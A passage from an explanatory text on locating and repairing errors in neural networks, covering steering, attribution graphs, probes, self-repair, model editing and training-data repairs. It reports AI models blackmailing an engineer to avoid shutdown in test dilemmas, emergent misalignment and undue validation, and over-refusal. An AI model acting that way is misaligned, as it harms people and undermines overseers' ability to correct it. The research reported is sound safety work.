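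They then steered with each latent, suppressing it in the faulty model to see whether the bad behaviour became rarer, and strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. In both tests, more of the latents selected by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Selection by activation difference also found some effective latents, though Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect it to do worse when fine-tuning has taught a model many things at once.

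Surprisingly, the same latent ranked first in both attribution rankings. Steering with it also produced each behaviour more strongly than steering with any other latent they tested, raising misalignment by 53 percent and undue validation by 40 percent. These are presumably percentage points, since the model they steered towards misalignment had shown none before. Because the latent ranked first before any steering, the result is more convincing than if it had only turned out to be the best of 200 candidates.

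They call it the "provocative" latent. The words most associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are largely heated political arguments. Steering the model with it produces aggressive and inflammatory answers.

In the first model, the bug is the inaccurate health information in the training data, and the latent is part of how training on it affects answers on other subjects. The result doesn't establish that the second model had a similar fault in its data. A developer could, however, use the latent's direction in Concept Influence, the method described in the previous section, to look for training examples that strengthened the latent.

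### Why steering is a separate check

Attribution uses gradients to estimate how a small change in the activations would affect existing answers. Steering makes a change to the activations, and a grader then judges the new answers the model writes. An estimate that was wrong because the output had levelled off, for example, would probably fail this test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared the results with the typical effects of steering with random latents, because almost any large change to the activations can alter a model's behaviour somehow.

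Steering a model strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes its answers incoherent or cuts them short, and OpenAI describes the technique as a "blunt instrument". Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent. Even then, steering may take an activation far beyond its usual range. If steering with a latent produces the behaviour in a healthy model, this shows that the latent *can* cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in the faulty model. Suppressing the latent in the faulty model tests this more directly.

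The two tests can also disagree. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines latents whose activations fell after training on bad advice. Many of these respond to explanations and practical advice. Restoring the latent whose activation had fallen most brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model. But many of the latents that best repaired the misaligned models did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. An engineer who tested them only in the original model would have wrongly dismissed them.

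### A wrong answer traced through its steps

An *attribution graph* is meant to show the intermediate steps between a prompt and one output token, including how features affect each other, which a list of important latents leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features that people can often interpret, much like the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Each point is an active feature, each line is an estimated effect of one feature on another, and a program removes the points and lines that matter least.

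In one case Lindsey and colleagues studied, a model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is a plausible guess because he works in that field, but he didn't write it. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the model had guessed at all, when it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

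Their graphs for other questions had suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. "Known answer" features, which respond to well-known people and subjects, suppress this group and allow the model to answer. For Batson, the "known answer" features stayed inactive and the model declined. For Karpathy, several were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, even though the model couldn't reliably name his papers.

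The researchers tested this by changing the features in the real model. When they strongly suppressed the "known answer" features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batson question, the model invented an answer. The error therefore came more from a signal that activates for familiar names, even when the model doesn't know the answer, than from what the model had learned about one paper. Correcting the paper's authorship in the training data wouldn't remove that signal.

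Such a clear result is not typical, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs describe the substitute model, which reproduces the real one imperfectly, and they take the attention patterns as given. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. Even in these experiments, they had to change features by much more than their normal activation to get an effect, which suggests that the graph had captured only part of the mechanism.

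Anthropic has released software that builds these graphs for popular open models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the graphs among the tools the company tried out to investigate the model's behaviour before release.

### What a linear probe can show about cause

A linear probe is much easier to build than any of this. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a message it wasn't trained on is polite, the activations contain information about politeness or something correlated with it. This doesn't show that the classifier being debugged uses that information.

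Suppose a layer has only two activations, p for politeness and b for mentions of damage. One classifier computes its "complaint" score as 2b, and another computes it as 2b − p. A probe can read politeness perfectly from p in both, so its accuracy is the same even though politeness affects the score only in the second. For the same reason, the probes that located faulty steps in agent runs can't show that the models used the information the probes read.

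A failed probe is also inconclusive. If the network represents politeness by whether two activations have the same sign, a linear probe may not detect it even though later layers can use that information. To test whether a probed feature causes an error, one has to change the activations along the probe's direction and run the rest of the network, which is a steering experiment.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps an AI agent predict what causes the model's behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations, such as a coding error, and edited the prompts to see which changes made each behaviour more or less common. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one of three tools that read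 the studied model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder.

None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output nearly always described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were usually already visible in the conversation, but almost never a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test linear probes, but a probe's output has the same limitation. They point out that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, and that readings may be more useful for complex ones such as deception.

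Dupre la Tour and Mossing also used a sparse autoencoder, with much better results. They could estimate each latent's effect on the answer with gradients and test it by steering, while the agent in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment could only read the activations.

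## Why errors in large networks resist localisation

The company could run all these tests on its classifier and still find no single component to repair. This is partly because of how networks store and combine information, and partly because search methods can identify the wrong part of the network.

### Features that share the same activations

A layer can represent more features than it has activations. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, it does this by giving each feature its own direction in the activations and letting the directions overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

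Suppose a layer of the complaints classifier has only two activations but represents three features, damage, politeness and refunds, as arrows at 120 degrees to each other. Later layers measure each feature by projecting the activations onto its arrow and setting negative results to zero. If a message contains only damage, at strength 1, the projections are 1 for damage and −0.5 for the other two, which become 0. If the message is equally polite, politeness adds −0.5 to the damage projection, reducing it to 0.5. The classifier might then miss a polite complaint, although it detects each feature correctly on its own.

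Ablation wouldn't isolate this problem. If the damage arrow lies along the first activation, setting that activation to zero reduces the reading for damage to 0, but also lowers the readings for politeness and refunds from 1 to 0.75.

Real models also spread information widely and reuse the same units. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, looked for the MLP units behind individual passages that language models had memorised, such as quotations and postal addresses, and switched those units off. In GPT-2 XL, switching off 0.1 percent of the units in each of 47 layers erased more of a passage than switching off the same number in any single layer except the first, where the change also badly damaged other passages. Switching off the units for one address often damaged other addresses too. Either the method failed to find the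 units specific to that address, or the model uses shared units for related text.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about which layers are involved in memorising text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites some work that points to the lower layers and other work in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced memorisation.

### Later layers that compensate

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 directly to the logit of a wrong answer, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.6. A backup head, as described in the previous section, might supply 1.0 of the missing 1.4, and a late MLP that usually pushes the leading answer down might push 0.4 less. An engineer who ranked heads only by the total change from removing them would place this head below one that adds 0.8 and has no backup.

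In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, which researchers call *self-repair*. They also found late MLPs that lower the score of the most probable token. They were surprised that the compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so encourages backups to form.

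*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a removed component, by ablating individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, over a million tokens. The model compensated for many heads in the later layers, including some in the last layer, where no further heads or MLPs can do so. This is probably because the model rescales its activations just before the output, so removing a large contribution enlarges what is left. The repair was imperfect and varied between prompts, so an engineer can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor.

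Self-repair hides a component's role because other components compensate when it is removed. An old workaround hid a fault in Claude's serving software in a similar way, but no change log records self-repair. Comparing a component's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it helps, as does ablating suspected backups together.

### Effects that don't add up

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many behaviours come from interactions among components in different layers. If so, testing components one at a time and adding up their effects can give the wrong total.

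*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this exhaustively on small groups of units. It follows a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 units from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote 20 similar two-step questions and, for each of three small models, kept those the model could solve. For each remaining question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP units and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the right one. Changing 12 random units never had this effect.

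Yavuz measured the effect of every possible subset of 12 units, 4,096 in all. On average, a subset had only 78 to 83 percent of the effect predicted by adding its units' separate effects, depending on the model. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of units passed the threshold for a reliable interaction. Both results can hold because small overlaps add up across the 66 pairs that 12 units form. If each pair overlapped by a third of one percent of the predicted total, the group's effect would fall 22 percent short, but no single pair would look important.

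Chang and colleagues' results show that when many units are selected, it can matter a lot whether they are tested separately or together. One of their methods switched off each unit separately and ranked the units by the damage. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, removing the top 0.5 percent lowered accuracy on the memorised passage by 26 percentage points. Removing the same number of units chosen by Hard Concrete, a method that learns which units to switch off together, lowered accuracy by 53 points.

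### Several explanations for one behaviour

In 17 of the 28 cases where Yavuz's groups changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it alone, so neither subset was necessary. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

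*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they computed simple logical functions. Several *circuits*, or sets of connected components, could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports similar results in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Changing the inputs but not the task produced circuits with different structures that could still replace one another.

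But when *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis, the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two engineers who find different circuits for the same error may have found two versions of one mechanism, or at least one of them may be wrong. They can test this by checking whether each circuit also works on the inputs the other engineer used.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of units can pass the usual checks without explaining how the model gets a particular answer. Setting 12 units in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the units' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.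 Zeroing had removed a constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that the units held information about any particular capital.

### Equally accurate models with different errors

A model's training data and design don't fully determine its errors, because training also depends on a *random seed*, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the MNLI sentence pairs, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On the misleading HANS pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. A cause of errors found in one copy could therefore be absent from another with the same accuracy on ordinary pairs.

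Suppose the company retrains its classifier with a new seed, and both versions make 200 errors but share only 120 of them. Changing the seed alone has corrected 80 errors and introduced 80 others. Someone who had also deleted a few suspicious training messages could easily credit the deletion with the 80 corrections.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 recalls facts, then edited weights in that region. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly.

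For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer in a run with a noisy subject. They then edited the layer to make the model give a false answer, and scored the edit as

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raised this from 0.02 to 0.95 would score 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

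Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because stronger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

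A ceiling explains part of this result. The editing method, ROME, averaged over 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks:

- making the model give the answer it had given when the subject was noisy
- erasing the fact
- strengthening the fact
- forcing the right answer even when the subject was noisy.

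Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variance, which left much unexplained. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself and the one where tracing was most useful. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

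Localisation may have failed, either because tracing didn't find where the model stores the fact or because the fact has no single location. Hase and colleagues prefer the explanation that tracing and editing have different aims. Tracing is used to find the activations that carry a fact during a run, while editing requires a place where a change can override that fact. Since each layer adds to the result of the layers before it, an edit at a different layer might outweigh the information already there. Their hypothesis is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

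The second reading fits the results better, since edits worked at nearly every layer. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. But it doesn't show that tracing is reliable, because the peak that tracing found in the middle layers nearly disappeared when Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects instead of adding noise. The experiments were also limited to short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

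### Patches that open a dormant pathway

An edit or patch can also work by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden activations, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always zero.

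Now suppose someone patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch adds half of this difference, 2, to each of the two activations. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the person had patched h₃. The patch changed the output by turning on h₂, although it appears to show where the network stores x.

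Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Copying all the activations of one MLP between sentences with the names in opposite orders strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8 percent. But copying only the activations along one direction in that MLP, which had been optimised to change the answer, reduced the preference by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the network, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. They also show that patches along one direction correspond closely to the weight changes that ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed in an MLP that doesn't store the fact, which would help explain Hase and colleagues' results.

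Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the test would also reject h₃ in the small network, because removing the part of that direction that does not affect the output leaves only 20 percent of the patch's effect. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since patching the learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so even a partial shift from one of them is meaningful.

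In debugging, it matters how the effect of patching one direction compares with the effect of patching the whole component. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole state raises a score by 2 and patching one direction raises it by 6, patching the rest must lower it by about 4. The direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the cause more cleanly.

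They found that such excesses come largely from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding the program for learning a direction with a larger effect. On a film review, the learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B's last state had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Training the program to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess across 14 models. An engineer who finds a promising direction should therefore also patch the whole component and report both effects.

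### Tests with a known answer

Chang and colleagues inserted new information into known weights in a model. They took 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each definition, they fine-tuned only a small random set of MLP weights until the model had memorised it. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find the units whose weights had changed.

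All five methods did much better than chance. When 0.1 percent of the units held the definition, the best method, Hard Concrete, listed 0.5 percent of all units, and in three of four models that list included over 80 percent of the units holding the definition. But the list was five times as long as it should have been, so at least 80 percent of the units on it were wrong. This was probably an easy case, because real training doesn't confine a fact to a small random set of weights.

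For passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, the researchers could measure only the effect of removing units. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, removing the 0.5 percent of units that Hard Concrete selected lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points and on other memorised passages by 14.7 points. Removing random units lowered both by about 0.2 points. The units Hard Concrete selected were therefore relevant to the target passage but not specific to it.

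The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares methods for finding circuits. It keeps between 0.1 and 50 percent of a model's connections and replaces the others with their values on a contrasting prompt. The remaining circuit should favour the right answer as strongly as the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on the benchmark. The table shows several versions of attribution patching that served as baselines. In the last three columns, 0 means that the circuit matches the full model.

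| Method | Finding a known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, choosing a name | Llama 3.1, arithmetic | Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Contrasting prompt, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
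| Contrasting prompt, gradients averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The best methods reproduce simple behaviours almost perfectly but do noticeably worse on hard science questions. A method that is good at finding the right circuit also seems not always to be good at reproducing a behaviour. Attribution patching with average activations was second best at finding the known circuit, but much worse than the other versions of attribution patching at reproducing GPT-2's choice of name. This comparison is loose because the known circuit is in a specially built model rather than in GPT-2.

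Three teams entered the circuit competition, and most of their scores matched or slightly beat the best baselines. One team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. This method gave some of the best scores, such as 0.01 (lower is better) for Qwen 2.5 on choosing a name, but it scored 0.45 for Llama 3.1 on simple multiple-choice questions, where a baseline scored 0.09. In a separate track on finding the activations that represent a given concept, the only entrant made significant gains, partly by using non-linear projections.

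Better tests would need more models with known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method finds a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers instead write a small program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and train another transformer to perform the same computation with more natural weights. In the paper, only 8 of 30 further cases trained this way passed the check.

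### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by finding the separate features behind a layer's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations of 100 numbers each, built from a set of 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

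They recovered almost only the most common features. This seriously limits debugging, because a rare error may well depend on a rare feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions in which they had set some parts to random values and then fixed or restricted them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. High scores on these tests therefore don't establish that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

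The restricted versions were only partly random, however. In the least restricted one, training could turn each latent's direction until its cosine similarity with the random starting direction fell to 0.8. The part perpendicular to the starting direction could then be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, which is enough to learn something useful.

People who use autoencoders for debugging can also reply that they don't need a complete list of true features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed only latents that affected bad answers, and they could test for that effect by steering. Neel Nanda, who worked on the dormant pathways research, describes his team's move towards testable tasks on today's models in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. By that standard, a latent can be useful even if it isn't one of the model's own features.

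This is a good defence of using autoencoders to find something that changes a model's behaviour. It is a weaker defence of using a latent's name as the explanation, because a latent named "provocative" may also represent other things. It also doesn't help when a search finds nothing, since the autoencoder may have missed the relevant feature.

### Where localisation has worked

Makelov and colleagues also describe a success in GPT-2 Small. Earlier research had found heads that signal to the name-copying heads which name is repeated. The signal passes through the list of numbers the model keeps for each token. Patching one direction in that list changed the answer in 74.8 percent of cases and reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7 percent, on average reversing it. Without the part of the direction that the following layers' weights can't read directly, the reduction was still 127.5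 percent. Patching the whole list gave 123.6 percent, so by Tanyel and Ayvaz's standard the learned direction's effect was somewhat inflated, but Makelov and colleagues had found the right place.

Lindsey and colleagues' "known answer" features and the latent behind two kinds of bad answer are other successes. In all three cases, the researchers started from a narrow contrast, such as between a familiar and an unfamiliar name, or between a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. They looked for directions or groups of features instead of assuming that one unit held the cause. They then tested their findings by changing those directions or features while the model ran, and had evidence beyond the score used to select them. None of these results required the cause to have a unique location.

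The company could begin with the activations from which its classifier computes the label, because any effect of "Thanks" has to pass through them. It could compare polite and plain versions of the same complaints, look for a direction that separates them, and test on new messages whether changing the activations along that direction corrects the label. This might show how politeness affects the label, but not which earlier layer was responsible.

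## Confirming the cause by repairing it

The company now has several possible causes for its classifier's errors, including too few negated messages in training, wrong labels and a large batch of polite notes. The most direct way to test a possible cause is to change it alone and see whether the failure disappears. This shows the actual effect of the change, which influence scores only estimate.

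A failure can also disappear while its cause remains. The company could add a rule that files every message containing "not" under "complaint". This would file "My parcel has not arrived" correctly without changing anything the classifier had learned, but it would misfile "I could not be happier".

### Making the repair a fair test

Before making a repair, the company should write down which errors it expects to disappear and which it expects to stay. If the classifier saw too few negations in training, adding some should bring the 45 errors on negated messages down towards 13, the number expected at the error rate of other messages. The other 155 errors should stay about the same. If annotators misread double negatives, correcting those labels should fix errors on messages like "I can't say I'm not disappointed" but not on messages like "My parcel has not arrived". Without a written prediction,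 it is easy to see which errors disappeared and then think of a reason why.

The repair should be as small as possible. Suppose the company trains the existing classifier a little further on 300 new negated messages and changes nothing else. If it also corrected old labels, it wouldn't know which change had worked. Retraining with a new random seed changes which messages the classifier gets wrong, and starting from the existing classifier should avoid much of that change.

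The company needs new negation pairs for the next test, because the 100 it wrote earlier helped to form the diagnosis. The new pairs should use different wording, such as "has yet to arrive". As before, in half of the pairs the negated message should be the one that isn't a complaint.

A *regression test* is a check, repeated after each change, that what used to work still works. Here the company can rerun all 2,000 test messages and look for new errors among the 1,800 that the classifier used to get right.

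Finally, the company needs a control repair. It trains a second copy of the classifier for the same number of steps on 300 messages without negations, with the same average length and the same share of complaints. If this copy also stops making most of its negation errors, the improvement came from the extra training or the extra complaints, and the negations contributed little.

Even a repair that passes all these tests may fit two diagnoses. The 300 new messages could work by outweighing old wrong labels, so their success doesn't show that the training data had too few negations. To separate the two explanations, the company could correct only the old labels in another copy. If correcting 40 labels removes the errors, the company could also restore the 40 wrong labels to check that the errors return.

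### Thirty errors corrected, twenty-five created

Suppose the 300 new messages have this effect on the test set:

| Messages | Errors before | Corrected | New | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With negation (150) | 45 | 28 | 3 | 20 |
| Without negation (1,850) | 155 | 2 | 22 | 175 |
| All (2,000) | 200 | 30 | 25 | 195 |

The repair removed more than half of the errors on negated messages, about as predicted, but on other messages it introduced 22 new errors and corrected only 2. Because these effects largely cancel, overall accuracy rises only from 90 to 90.25 percent, which looks like no effect. If the repair were equally likely to correct or break an answer on the other messages, 22 or more of these 24 changes would be new errors about once in 56,000 tries.

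The 22 new errors need their own diagnosis. If most of the added messages were about missing parcels, the classifier may have learned that "arrived" signals a complaint. The company could then try again with negated messages on more varied subjects. Whether the first version is already an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since ignoring a complaint may be much worse than sending a happy customer to the complaints team.

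### What each kind of repair can confirm

| Repair | What success supports | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The model can do what is wanted when told to | Minutes of work, plus extra text in every request | The fault may stay in the weights and return without the instruction |
| Added data | More examples of this kind help | Writing and labelling examples, then training | Good examples can make up for a different fault |
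| Corrected data | The old examples taught the error | Finding the faulty examples, then retraining | If other examples teach the same thing, a real cause can look harmless |
| Changed reward | The reward encouraged the behaviour | A new reinforcement learning run | Reused outputs can carry the habit into the next model |
| Weight edit | Changing these weights can override the error | Little computation, but access to the weights | The edit may work in a place that didn't cause the error |
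| Steering | This direction can control the behaviour | Access to the activations in every run | Strong steering can disrupt other behaviour |

A prompt instruction is the easiest repair, but it provides little evidence about training. An instruction not to mention goblins could suppress the word while leaving the tendency in the weights. GPT-5.5 had this tendency even though OpenAI had already retired the Nerdy personality.

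Prompt changes can also do unexpected harm. The developers of Mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, reworded its instructions for submitting finished work. They renamed the submission command and added that the agent could not read, edit or test anything after submitting. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tested both versions of the prompt on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved fell from 56.4 to 50.6 percent with the new wording.

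Adding training data is often the most practical repair, and Zeng and colleagues used the weaknesses that EvalTree found to choose which data to add. If the model then improves, this shows that it benefits from more training on a skill, but not why it was weak at that skill.

Weight edits are easy to overinterpret, since Hase and colleagues found that they succeed at nearly every layer, whether or not causal tracing identifies that layer. Edits meant to remove knowledge are also hard to verify. *Unlearning* methods train a model to forget certain knowledge, and developers usually judge them by whether the model stops answering questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models after unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead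 of removing it. Judged by test scores alone, these methods would have passed as successful repairs.

### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

If influence functions have found the training examples behind a behaviour, deleting those examples should weaken the behaviour. In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* and compared deletion with two other repairs of the same examples.

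The behaviour was *abstention*, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. For each of four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on abstention, then took the top and bottom 2.5 percent.

In one of the "helpful" examples, a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland is declined because Alice is fictional. In one of the "harmful" examples, a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" is answered with a comparison anyway.

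Luo and colleagues deleted each set, doubled its weight in training, or kept its questions and rewrote its answers. Some rewrites declined to answer the question and others answered it. They made the same changes to random sets of equal size. Every run started from the same base model and used the same order of examples, and they compared each modified run with an unmodified one throughout training.

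Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and these were no more reliable than the effects of changing random examples. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples worked much better. The model abstained more often when the new answers declined and less often when they didn't. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples.

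Rewriting the "helpful" examples often had a large early effect that faded, while the effect of rewriting the "harmful" ones could grow as training went on. A team that tested only one checkpoint could therefore choose the wrong repair. In Gemma3-4B, however, rewriting the "harmful" examples did not have the largest final effect.

If deleting the top-ranked examples doesn't fix the error, the ranking may have been wrong, or other examples may have taught the same thing. Dai and colleagues found large effects when they removed the most influential 2.5 percent of sentences, but they trained small models from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have learned when to decline, which could make any one set of examples less important.

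Successful rewriting is also ambiguous evidence, because rewriting removes the old answers and adds new ones that directly teach the desired behaviour. Luo and colleagues accept that it doesn't test the influence estimate itself. It shows that these examples are good places to make a repair, but not that their original answers caused the behaviour.

The random sets show how much the choice of examples contributed. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of dangerous requests with OLMo2-7B. The table gives the scores on two safety tests, where a higher score means a safer model. The unmodified model scored 0.79 on WildJailbreak and 0.84 on HarmBench.

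| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak: "helpful" / random | HarmBench: "helpful" / random |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.63 |
| Doubled in weight | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| Deleted | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.81 |

On WildJailbreak, teaching the model to comply lowered its score nearly as much with random examples as with influential ones. Without this random control, the fall from 0.79 to 0.33 with influential examples would have looked like strong evidence for the influence ranking.

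The safer model also did worse on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals. Its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 after the "helpful" examples were rewritten to refuse, but only to 0.50 after random examples were rewritten. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that the model refused too many harmless requests. That may not fully explain the drop, because the score also fell to 0.25 when the same "helpful" examples taught the model to comply.

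### Training on the test and training more broadly

A repair can also work on new examples and still be too narrow, if they closely resemble the training cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

For their first repair, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. Fine-tuning on responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation lowered it to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1 percent.

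The repair succeeded on those tests, but training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The training also made the original tests less useful, because a low score no longer meant that the model behaved well elsewhere.

A different dataset achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had no harmful action to take. This training did carry over to the audits, where the resulting model performed best overall of those compared.

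To find out why the advice worked, the researchers left out steps of the process that produced it. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Leaving out the step that improved the users' questions made no clear difference. The improvement therefore depended on the quality of the answers, not just the subject of the conversations.

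In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises helped slightly, even though the model never needed the tools.

Kutasov and colleagues had considered three possible causes: safety training that accidentally rewarded the behaviour, side effects of other training, and gaps in safety training that let the model fall back on what it had learned from its original training text. They favour the third. It fits both the success of the stories and the finding that misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

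The repairs alone don't prove the cause, since good examples could also counteract a bad reward. Behaviour also improved during reinforcement learning, even in the baseline model. This is stronger evidence, because behaviour should have got worse if the safety rewards were the cause. But these runs used only exercises aimed at preventing harm, so they are weaker evidence against side effects from other training, such as coding.

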